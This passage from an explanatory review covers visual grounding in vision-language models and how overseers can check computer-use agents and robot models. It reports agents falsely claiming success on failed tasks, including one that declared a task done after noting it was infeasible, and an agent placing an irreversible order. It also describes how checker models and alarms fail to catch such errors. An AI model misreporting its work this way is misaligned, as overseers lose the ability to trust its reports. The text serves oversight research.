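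These results mostly support redundancy as the explanation. Deleting three quarters of Qwen3-VL-4B's image tokens at random lowered its score by about 3 points, while removing three quarters of the picture lowered it by 18. Random deletion leaves tokens from every part of the picture, and the encoder has already mixed information between neighboring patches, as Lan and colleagues acknowledge. They call the two results qualitatively similar, but the sixfold difference suggests that most of the deleted tokens duplicated information in the remaining ones.

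The errors on the partly blackened pictures also look more like the result of using the image than of ignoring it. In a version of the test that allowed "unknown" as an answer, Qwen3-VL-8B recognized 58% of the objects that had been in the original pictures but answered correctly for 96% of those that had not. A model that uses the image should stop reporting an object once a black area hides it, even though "yes" is still the answer in the key.

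The strongest evidence that models neglect the image comes from changing the object in question. The researchers selected questions whose correct answer was "yes", then blacked out the object's exact pixels, blacked out a box around it, or used an image editor to replace it with something else. The table shows how often models still answered "yes".

| Model | Original | Object's pixels black | Box black | Object replaced |
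|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 97% | 87% | 71% | 63% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 96% | 83% | 59% | 50% |
| InternVL3-8B | 97% | 80% | 57% | 37% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 96% | 90% | 74% | 35% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 99% | 94% | 84% | 34% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 93% | 75% | 44% | 27% |

The two kinds of covering are hard to interpret. Blacking out only a glove's pixels leaves a glove-shaped outline, and a black box over a baseball player's hand is no evidence that the glove is absent. When the object is replaced, the right answer is clearly "no", but the models still answered "yes" for 27% to 63% of the 117 edited pictures. On ordinary pictures without the object, they wrongly answered "yes" at most 12% of the time. The rest of the scene apparently triggers a prior that the object is present, so the prior doesn't come from the question alone.

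Such errors can hide a large change in confidence. For questions whose original answer was "yes", *Seeing without Looking* reports that the average log-odds of "yes" fell from 4.56 (odds of about 96 to 1) to 1.05 (about 3 to 1) when the object was replaced. A test that records only the answer would show no change.

Research on pruning, which deletes image tokens to save computing time, also suggests that redundancy depends on the task. In *Disagree to Prune* (2026), one method kept only 2.5% of a model's tokens, which lowered the model's score from 83.5 to 60.9 on VQA v2 and from 92.2 to 20.8 on questions about documents. The model needed the deleted tokens to read small text. *Not All Redundant Tokens Are Alike* (2026) identifies groups of tokens that can be removed without hurting performance, and sometimes improving it, which could explain the small improvements on POPE. *When Token Pruning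 is Worse than Random* (2025) found that removing every image token has little effect after a certain layer, which varies by dataset. By then, the model has presumably copied the information it needs to other positions.

*Are We Evaluating VLM Token Pruning Right?* (2026) notes that an overall score can also stay level while individual answers change, because pruning corrects some answers and spoils others. Deleting tokens from matched pairs of images would show more directly whether the model neglects the image or the deleted tokens were redundant. If the model still answers correctly for both images, the remaining tokens contain enough evidence. If it gave the same answer for both before any deletion, it wasn't using the difference between them.

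### Plausible and faithful grounding

A model's grounding is plausible if the model highlights the region a person would choose, and faithful if that region caused its answer. A model asked about a banana's color might highlight the banana but answer "yellow" because of its language prior, in which case its grounding would be plausible but not faithful.

Reich, Putze and Schultz (2023), in *Measuring Faithful and Plausible Visual Grounding in VQA*, test both properties by running a model three times: with all the detected objects in an image, with only those relevant to the question, and with only the irrelevant ones. An answer counts as well grounded if

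answer(all) = answer(relevant only) and answer(all) ≠ answer(irrelevant only)

The second condition is needed because a model that ignored images would always meet the first. The measure is plausible because it uses human-style annotations of the relevant objects, and faithful because it tests the model by changing the input. An answer can be well grounded but still wrong, for example if the model relies on the right animal but misidentifies it.

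On GQA, the share of well-grounded answers ranged from 22.6% to 36.2% across nine older models, and a model's accuracy didn't predict its share. OSCAR+ had the highest accuracy, at 70.5%, but only 26.4% of its answers were well grounded. VLR, a model built from separate reasoning steps, had the highest share of well-grounded answers, at 36.2%, with an accuracy of 57.3%.

The low percentages partly reflect chance. On a yes/no question, a perfectly grounded model shown only irrelevant objects would have to guess. It would repeat its original answer about half the time, and each repetition would count as bad grounding. Incomplete annotations also cause errors. If a question is about the color of one soccer player's jersey, the "irrelevant" objects may include teammates wearing the same color. The comparison between models is therefore more reliable than the percentages.

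### Why heat maps and written reasoning are not enough

Heat maps color the parts of an image that seem to matter most to an answer, but different methods produce different maps. Reich and colleagues compared three methods on one model and the same well-grounded answers. The objects that people considered relevant matched the top of the ranking 60.9% of the time for attention, 29.8% for a method that removes one object at a time, and 10.4% for a gradient-based method. At most one of these rankings can accurately show what the model relied on. In earlier experiments that Reich and Schultz describe, methods that change the input gave the most faithful results.

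An attention map can show more attention to the image when the answer is wrong than when it is right. Abhinandan and colleagues examined 150 questions that Qwen3-VL-8B answered correctly when the question came after the image but incorrectly when it came before. Attention from the final position to the image peaked at 23.7% for the wrong answers and 9.4% for the right ones.

They then blocked the final position's attention to the image at every layer, using a separate set of 250 pairs. When the question came after the image, accuracy didn't change. Information from the image could still reach the answer through the question's words, which had already attended to the image. A heat map of the final position's attention would not show this route.

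Written reasoning has a similar weakness, since a model can describe in detail an image it never received. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* tests whether eight open models mention an object when removing it from the image changes their answer probabilities. The average correlation between the size of the change and a mention of the object was only 0.20 on one dataset and 0.13 on another when the models reasoned before answering, and 0.30 and 0.26 when they explained their answers afterward. Reasoning written before an answer is therefore not necessarily a better guide to what caused the answer than an explanation written afterward.

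A simpler score in the same study made the models look far more faithful, at 86% to 96%. It counts a failure only when the answer changes and the explanation omits the removed object. If removing an object changes 10% of answers, a model that never mentions it would still score 90%.

*Uncovering Faithfulness Gaps in VLMs via Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing* (2026) edits the visual features a model cites to explain its answer, then asks the question again. If those features were the main reason for the answer, the answer should change. If other evidence still supports the answer, it may stay the same, but the model should cite that evidence instead.

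### What a reliable test needs

1. The test should record each model's own prior by asking the same questions without the images, using more than one prompt. Otherwise, a designer may count an item as a conflict for a model that never expected the usual answer.

2. Each question needs matched images: one for which the usual answer is right, one for which it is wrong, and one with only an irrelevant change. Without the ordinary image, a model that simply prefers unusual answers can look grounded. Without the irrelevant change, so can a model that reacts to any difference.

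3. Scores need a correction for chance that fits how models guess. Reporting the pairs with both answers right, both wrong and the same answer twice keeps lucky guesses from passing as vision. Filtering out questions that models guess correctly, as B-Clean does, changes the mix of questions as well.

4. The test should include several kinds and degrees of shift, such as real swaps, edits and missing evidence, across different subjects. A method can otherwise succeed by exploiting the way one benchmark was built, as inverted guessing did on VQA-CP, or by detecting traces of editing.

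5. The same trained model should face every condition, with the same prompt format and decoding method. Teney and colleagues showed that retraining a model before testing it on ordinary questions can hide the damage a debiasing method has done.

6. The final items should be new to the model, including the images and the exceptions they show. A model that has trained on pictures of three-legged ostriches may answer "three" from memory. The risk is practical: Zhang and colleagues report that one public training set contains 92.3% of the test cases in a pathology benchmark, and *NaturalBench* found that training on half of its items raised GPT-4o's group accuracy on the other half by about 10 points.

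## Overseeing agents that act on what they see

An agent that operates a computer works in a loop. Software captures a screenshot, a model reads it and chooses an action such as a click, and the software carries out the action and captures the next screenshot. The loop ends when the model signals that the task is finished. Every action depends on the model's reading of the screen, so one misreading can spoil every later step.

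### How a misread screen becomes an action

Suppose an agent is entering expenses in an online form. It clicks "Save", but the date is missing, so the form rejects the entry and shows a short error message. The agent writes "The expense is saved" and opens the next form. The agent's mistake could have happened at any of four steps.

| Step | What goes wrong | What the log contains |
|---|---|---|
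| Capturing the screen | The software sends no screenshot, or one from before the click | "The expense is saved", with no image or an outdated one |
| Reading the screen | The model doesn't make out the error message, or its expectation of success outweighs it | "The expense is saved", beside an image that shows the error |
| Choosing the next action | The model notes the error but opens the next form anyway | A remark about the error, then an unrelated click |
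| Reporting | The final summary omits the error | Signs of trouble in the steps, then "Done" |

An overseer who reads only the agent's text can't tell real success from a failure to capture or read the image correctly, so the log has to include the exact image the model received and the time the software captured it.

*Understanding Tool-Mediated Interaction Failures in Agentic GUI Software* (2026) traced 88 of 335 failures to capture failures, in which the screen evidence was nonexistent, stale or not tied to the right target. One desktop agent, Clevrr-Computer, gave its vision model a fixed screen size of 1920 × 1080 pixels, whatever the real size.

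Researchers have also documented agents misreading screens. In one case from *HalluClear* (2026), an agent misjudged a screen that clearly showed three digits of a PIN already entered. *Naive Visual Memory is Not Enough* (2026) describes a model that says an image is selected when the screenshot shows a selected text box. In *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026), an agent misread a visible detail and then placed an order it couldn't reverse. These cases don't show whether a language prior or poor vision was responsible.

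### What computer-use agents report when they fail

In *CURA*, Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues (2026) tested a Qwen3.7-Plus agent on 361 desktop tasks. It fully solved 290, and it claimed success at the end of 64 of the 71 it failed. The agent could declare failure at any time but never did in about 9,100 model calls.

The agent's claims of success were correct 80.7% of the time. Since it solved 80.3% of all tasks, an overseer learned almost nothing from reading them. Claims by UI-TARS-1.5-7B, a weaker agent, were somewhat more informative. It solved 32.1% of the tasks, and 44.9% of its claims of success were correct.

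Many of these agents' false reports came after the agent had noticed a problem. In one run, the Qwen agent wrote that it should declare the task infeasible, then reported it as done. Phrases such as "not working" or "different approach" appeared in 83% of failed runs and 45% of successful ones, although failed runs were also 2.4 times as long. Coding agents, which work mostly with text, also overstate their success. Such overstatements accounted for 69.3% of the unfaithful claims in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026). A false report of success alone is therefore not evidence of a visual failure.

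*Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (Yin, Guan and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to the expense form example. Its benchmark, BreakingWeb, runs each of 519 tasks twice, first on a normal website and then on a version with a planted problem. For example, the page may ignore a click, or display "Saved" when the server has saved nothing. A program then checks the data on the server, regardless of what the agent reports.

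For six agents that read web pages as text, the average pass rate fell by 22.9 percentage points when the sites had planted problems. Of the tasks on these sites that the agents declared finished, they had failed 54% to 85%, depending on the agent. People's first-attempt pass rate fell by 10.0 points.

Three of the models also ran as agents that saw only screenshots. The table shows their results on tasks that mainly require checking whether an action worked.

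| Model and input | Passed, normal site | Passed, planted problem | Share of passes lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, page text | 80.2% | 40.8% | 49% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, screenshots | 43.7% | 15.5% | 65% |
| GPT-5.4, page text | 71.8% | 35.2% | 51% |
| GPT-5.4, screenshots | 19.7% | 5.6% | 72% |
| Opus 4.7, page text | 71.8% | 39.4% | 45% |
| Opus 4.7, screenshots | 49.3% | 15.5% | 69% |

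The screenshot agents lost a larger share of their passes, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of vision. These agents often had trouble operating the page at all, which accounted for most of their failures across the benchmark. The benchmark also guarantees only that each problem is detectable through the page's code, a server status code or the contents of a form, which a screenshot may not show.

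A forged "Saved" message also tests something other than visual grounding, because an agent fooled by it has read the screen correctly but hasn't checked the saved data. In one run, Gemini 3.1 Pro submitted a product return, received a forged success response and declared the task finished without checking the order's status. Text agents faced forged server success responses in 16.2% of their runs on altered sites, and they failed 70% of those runs.

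Evidence from agents in everyday use is limited. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) analyzed users' accounts of failures and found that 10.3% involved an agent misreporting its own actions and 3.2% an agent misreporting the environment it worked in. These figures can't show how often deployed agents misread a screen, because people choose which failures to post about and the categories don't separate visual errors from others.

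### Robots that repeat familiar motions

A vision-language-action model turns camera images and an instruction into a robot's movements. Many researchers test these models on LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks with household objects. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out in *LIBERO-PRO* that LIBERO's test tasks are the same as its training tasks, apart from barely visible shifts in where objects start.

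Three models that had scored above 90% were retested with altered objects, positions, instructions and surroundings. Their scores fell to nearly zero under many changes of position or task. OpenVLA and π0 failed completely once an object was more than 0.2 units from its usual place, and the newer π0.5 failed completely beyond about 0.4 units.

Their demonstrations use the instruction to put a bottle of salad dressing in a basket:

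- When a can of alphabet soup replaced the bottle, the robot grasped the soup.
- When the bottle was gone, it closed its gripper on empty air where the bottle usually stood.
- When the instruction was a meaningless string such as "xxx", it picked up the salad dressing anyway.

The robot still made the motion when given a meaningless instruction, so the familiar scene was enough to trigger it. Vision or habit overrode the words, which is the reverse of a language prior. The result with the missing bottle is harder to interpret, because either the instruction or the rest of the scene could have triggered the motion. Removing the bottle and giving a meaningless instruction together would help to separate the two. If the robot still reached for the empty spot, the original instruction wasn't necessary.

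Other experiments confirm that robot models can neglect instructions. In *LangForce* (2026), a model trained without instructions succeeded on 44.6% of tasks, compared with 47.8% for one trained with them. This parallels high blind accuracy in VQA. If each scene in training goes with one task, the model can infer the task from the image, so the instruction adds little.

*When Vision Overrides Language* (2026) found that models kept a high success rate on LIBERO without instructions, except on the Goal part of the benchmark, where the scene stays the same and the instruction determines the task. *Stable Language Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) found the same pattern when it replaced every instruction with a generic command such as "do something", as did *LIBERO-Plus* (2025) when it tested models with altered instructions.

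| Part of LIBERO | Generic command, π0 with added guidance | Altered instructions, OpenVLA-OFT |
|---|---|---|
| Object | 96.2% | 99.0% |
| Spatial | 79.0% | 80.5% |
| Long | 69.4% | 87.0% |
| Goal | 5.4% | 53.2% |

A high score with altered instructions can therefore mean either that a model understands the new wording or that it ignores instructions, so the Goal tasks are the more informative test.

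Words can also override vision in robots. *Seeing Is Not Reaching* (2026) describes instructions that directly trigger a familiar motion instead of guiding the robot to where the object is. Some fixes for models that neglect instructions increase the influence of language overall, which can also strengthen this shortcut. The paper's method makes the model rely more on words to locate the object and reduces their direct effect on the motion. An overseer therefore has to know which input is dominating before choosing a fix.

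Newer models are less brittle, at least under moderate changes. *LIBERO-Plus* varies seven factors, including the camera angle, lighting and the robot's starting position. OpenVLA-OFT averaged 69.6% overall but 31.9% when the starting position changed. In *RoboSeed* (2026), ABot-M0 scored 96.75% on LIBERO and 80.03% on *LIBERO-Plus* with no further training. *ΔWAM* (2026) reports 87.8% for its own model and 85.7% for π0.5, one of the models that did badly when *LIBERO-PRO* moved the objects. The near-zero scores thus apply to particular changes, and all of these results come from simulations.

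### Why a second model is a weak check

An obvious safeguard is to have a second model look at the same screen. How much it helps depends on whether the two models make the same mistakes:

P(both wrong) = P(agent wrong) × P(checker wrong | agent wrong)

Suppose the agent and the checker each err on 30% of conflict cases, where the screen contradicts what the model expects. If their errors are independent, both err on 9% of these cases (0.3 × 0.3). If the checker errs on 80% of the cases that the agent gets wrong, both err on 24% (0.3 × 0.8). The table shows 100 conflict cases, assuming that two wrong answers always match, as they would if both models followed the same prior.

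| | Independent errors | Shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 49 | 64 |
| Both wrong | 9 | 24 |
| Disagree, so a person takes a look | 42 | 12 |
| Wrong answers among those the checker approves | 16% | 27% |

When the models share errors, the check lowers the error rate among approved answers only from 30% to 27%. It also looks more reassuring, because the models disagree in 12 cases instead of 42. Low disagreement can mean that both models are accurate or that they make the same errors.

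Two models are likely to share some priors, since both learn from large collections of similar text. The ViSiP-Bench results showed that models don't share all their priors, but that comparison covered answers given without the image. An overseer needs to know how often two models make the same error when they are given the image.

Published examples show that shared errors happen, but not how often. *OSReward* (2026), a benchmark for models that judge computer-use agents, includes a failed run that several judges accepted as a success. In another case, the agent's account outweighed the evidence on the screen, even though the command the task required never appeared in the terminal.

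The company Mercor (2026) gave models a photograph of a rash and a description of a patient who had been hiking in a rural area. Every model diagnosed Lyme disease, although the rash lacked the bull's-eye pattern and the answer key listed an infected bug bite. Claude Opus 4.8 considered an infected bite in four of its five runs but recommended the Lyme treatment in all five. A panel of these models would have agreed unanimously on Lyme disease. This is a single case, and the answer key is open to dispute because Lyme rashes often lack the bull's-eye.

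A checker is more likely to repeat the agent's error if it reads the agent's explanation first. *Reflection with Action-Induced Visual Differences for Desktop GUI Agents* (2026) gives the checking model screenshots from before and after an action, along with a written description of the changes. Its prompt even tells the model to "absolutely trust the text" if the two conflict, which means accepting any error in the description over what the screenshots show.

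That prompt also lets the model assume success in the occasional case where a correct click changes nothing visible, such as choosing a color before drawing. *EchoPath* (2026) instead treats an unchanged screen as a sign that the action was blocked, and accepts success only if the result is visible or other evidence proves it. This stricter rule will raise some false alarms over harmless clicks, but it is safer for "Save" or "Pay".

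A checker that looks at only one screenshot may not have enough evidence to detect a failure. When Kumar and colleagues asked a language model to judge from one screenshot whether something had gone wrong, it scored 0.497 at separating failed runs from successful ones, where 0.5 is chance. Giving the checker different evidence may therefore improve its judgments more than changing the model would.

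### Confirming the image and stopping without it

The easiest check is to have software confirm, before the model runs, that an image exists, opens correctly, has the expected dimensions and is newer than the last action. This takes almost no compute and catches lost or outdated screenshots, but it can't show whether the model will use the image.

If the check fails, the software should try again or stop, not leave the decision to the model. Asadi and colleagues warn that an image can go missing inside a larger chain of agents, and that the resulting mirage may end up in reports or clinical decisions.

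Telling agents when to stop is a weaker safeguard. *Do GUI Agents Know When Not to Act?* (2026) adds a sentence to agents' prompts telling them to end with a failure status if the task instruction contradicts itself or doesn't match the screen. Such a sentence is easy to add, but the agent that Kumar and colleagues tested already had a way to declare failure and never used it.

A separate stage in the same system worked better. Before the agent acted, this stage used file reads, web searches and other harmless commands to check whether the task was possible. It refused 20 of 27 impossible tasks and no possible ones. It let the other seven through, so the agent also needs supervision once it starts acting.

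### Comparing answers with and without the image

Asadi and colleagues also recommend comparing a model's answer with the one it gives without an image. They point to their companion study, *MARCUS* (O'Sullivan, Asadi and colleagues, 2026), which presents a system for reading heart tests. The system has separate expert models for electrocardiograms (ECGs), ultrasound and magnetic resonance imaging, and a coordinating program that sends them questions and combines their answers.

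The documentation for the code, AshleyLab's *MARCUS* (2026), describes the check in three steps:

1. The program rephrases the question three times, sends each version to the expert separately and compares the answers.
2. It asks the question again without the image. A similarly confident answer counts as a possible mirage.
3. It computes a confidence score from how well the rephrased answers agree and how much the answer changes when the image is gone. If the score is low, the system declines to answer or adds a warning.

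AshleyLab reports a mirage rate of 0% for the whole system, compared with about 38% for GPT-5 Thinking and 35% for Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Think. Asadi and colleagues say the expert models' individual mirage rates are comparable to those of leading models, and they attribute the system's 0% rate to the comparison it performs.

If no image arrives, the runs "with" and "without" the image receive the same input, so their answers should almost always match and trigger the warning. A simple check for the file would catch the same problem. The comparison is more useful when an image does arrive and the model ignores it.

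Its main weakness is that it may flag a correct reading of a normal ECG if the expert would have guessed "normal" anyway. Asadi and colleagues say that diagnostic accuracy did not drop, but a hospital would also need to know how often the system withholds or qualifies correct answers. AshleyLab's documentation doesn't include that rate.

The comparison can also miss a problem if it only removes the image. *ECG Mirage* (2026) tested whether models that already had a patient's health record made better predictions with the patient's ECG, another patient's ECG or none. On one prediction task, Qwen3.5-4B scored 52.3% with the patient's ECG, 52.5% with another patient's and 53.4% with none. MedGemma did better with the right ECG than with none, but another patient's ECG helped just as much. Removing the ECG would have suggested that MedGemma was using the patient's results, while swapping in another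 patient's ECG showed that the improvement didn't depend on whose ECG it was.

Asking three rephrased questions and one without the image takes at least four model calls per answer. If an agent makes one call at each of 50 steps, checking every step this way would raise the total to at least 200. An overseer could use the check only for actions that are hard to reverse.

Asking the model for the exact text of the message on the screen is a better check than asking "Did the form save?", because the model can guess a yes or no but is much less likely to guess the exact wording.

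### Reading the state from another source

For the expense form, the most reliable check is to query the list of saved expenses, because this doesn't depend on the model's vision or on a prior that two models share. Yin and colleagues likewise suggest that text-based agents reread the relevant data before declaring a task finished. BreakingWeb's forged server responses show that a "success" reply to the save request isn't enough, so the agent or overseer has to look up the saved record.

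This check requires access to each application's data and a definition of the correct result. It should also cover unwanted changes, since an agent that marks five emails as read may mark a sixth by mistake. Some results, such as how a drawing looks, have no useful record outside the image. A robot gripper's position can show whether it closed on an object, but not whether the object was salad dressing or soup.

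Where no such record exists, the agent's behavior offers some clues. The alarm that Kumar and colleagues built follows six signals, including the length of the agent's output, repeated screens and phrases that suggest trouble. At each step t, it combines them into a score S and updates a running total W:

W_t = max(0, W_(t−1) + S_t − 0.5)

The alarm sounds when W reaches a threshold, which was 16.97 at one setting. If S is 1.5 at every step, W rises by 1 each time and the alarm sounds at step 17. For it to sound within eight steps, S would have to average about 2.6.

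At this setting, the alarm caught 42.3% of failures, typically 31 steps before the run ended, and sounded in 6.6% of successful runs. It needs no extra language-model calls. But it caught only 22% of failures in browser tasks and none in document or media-player tasks, where agents tended to fail quickly and confidently. The alarm would probably miss an agent that misreads "not saved" as "saved" and finishes at once.

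The response to an alarm also matters. With the alarm set to be slightly more sensitive, stopping every flagged run lowered the share of tasks solved by eight percentage points, because some of those runs would have succeeded. Kumar and colleagues also reran 70 failed tasks and had a stronger model step in after an alarm. It stepped in on 38 of them, and 23 of the 70 succeeded, though some of the 23 might have succeeded on a second attempt without help.

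### Planting scenes that contradict expectation

An overseer can also test an agent, before and during use, with scenes that differ from what the agent would expect. BreakingWeb is a good example to follow because it pairs each altered task with a normal one and checks the result on the server. In a test account, the "Save" button might do nothing on some runs. In a supervised robot trial, someone might remove the bottle. Including the normal versions would expose an agent that always reports failure.

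These tests require a safe copy of the environment and take up the agent's time. They also cover only the problems that someone thought to plant. Even if an agent handles 60 planted failures without a mistake, its true error rate on such cases could be as high as about 5%.

An overseer can use the same scenes to measure what share of the agent's errors a checker also makes. If the agent gets 30 of 100 conflict scenes wrong and the checker also gets 24 of those 30 wrong, the estimated share is 80%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 63% to 90%.
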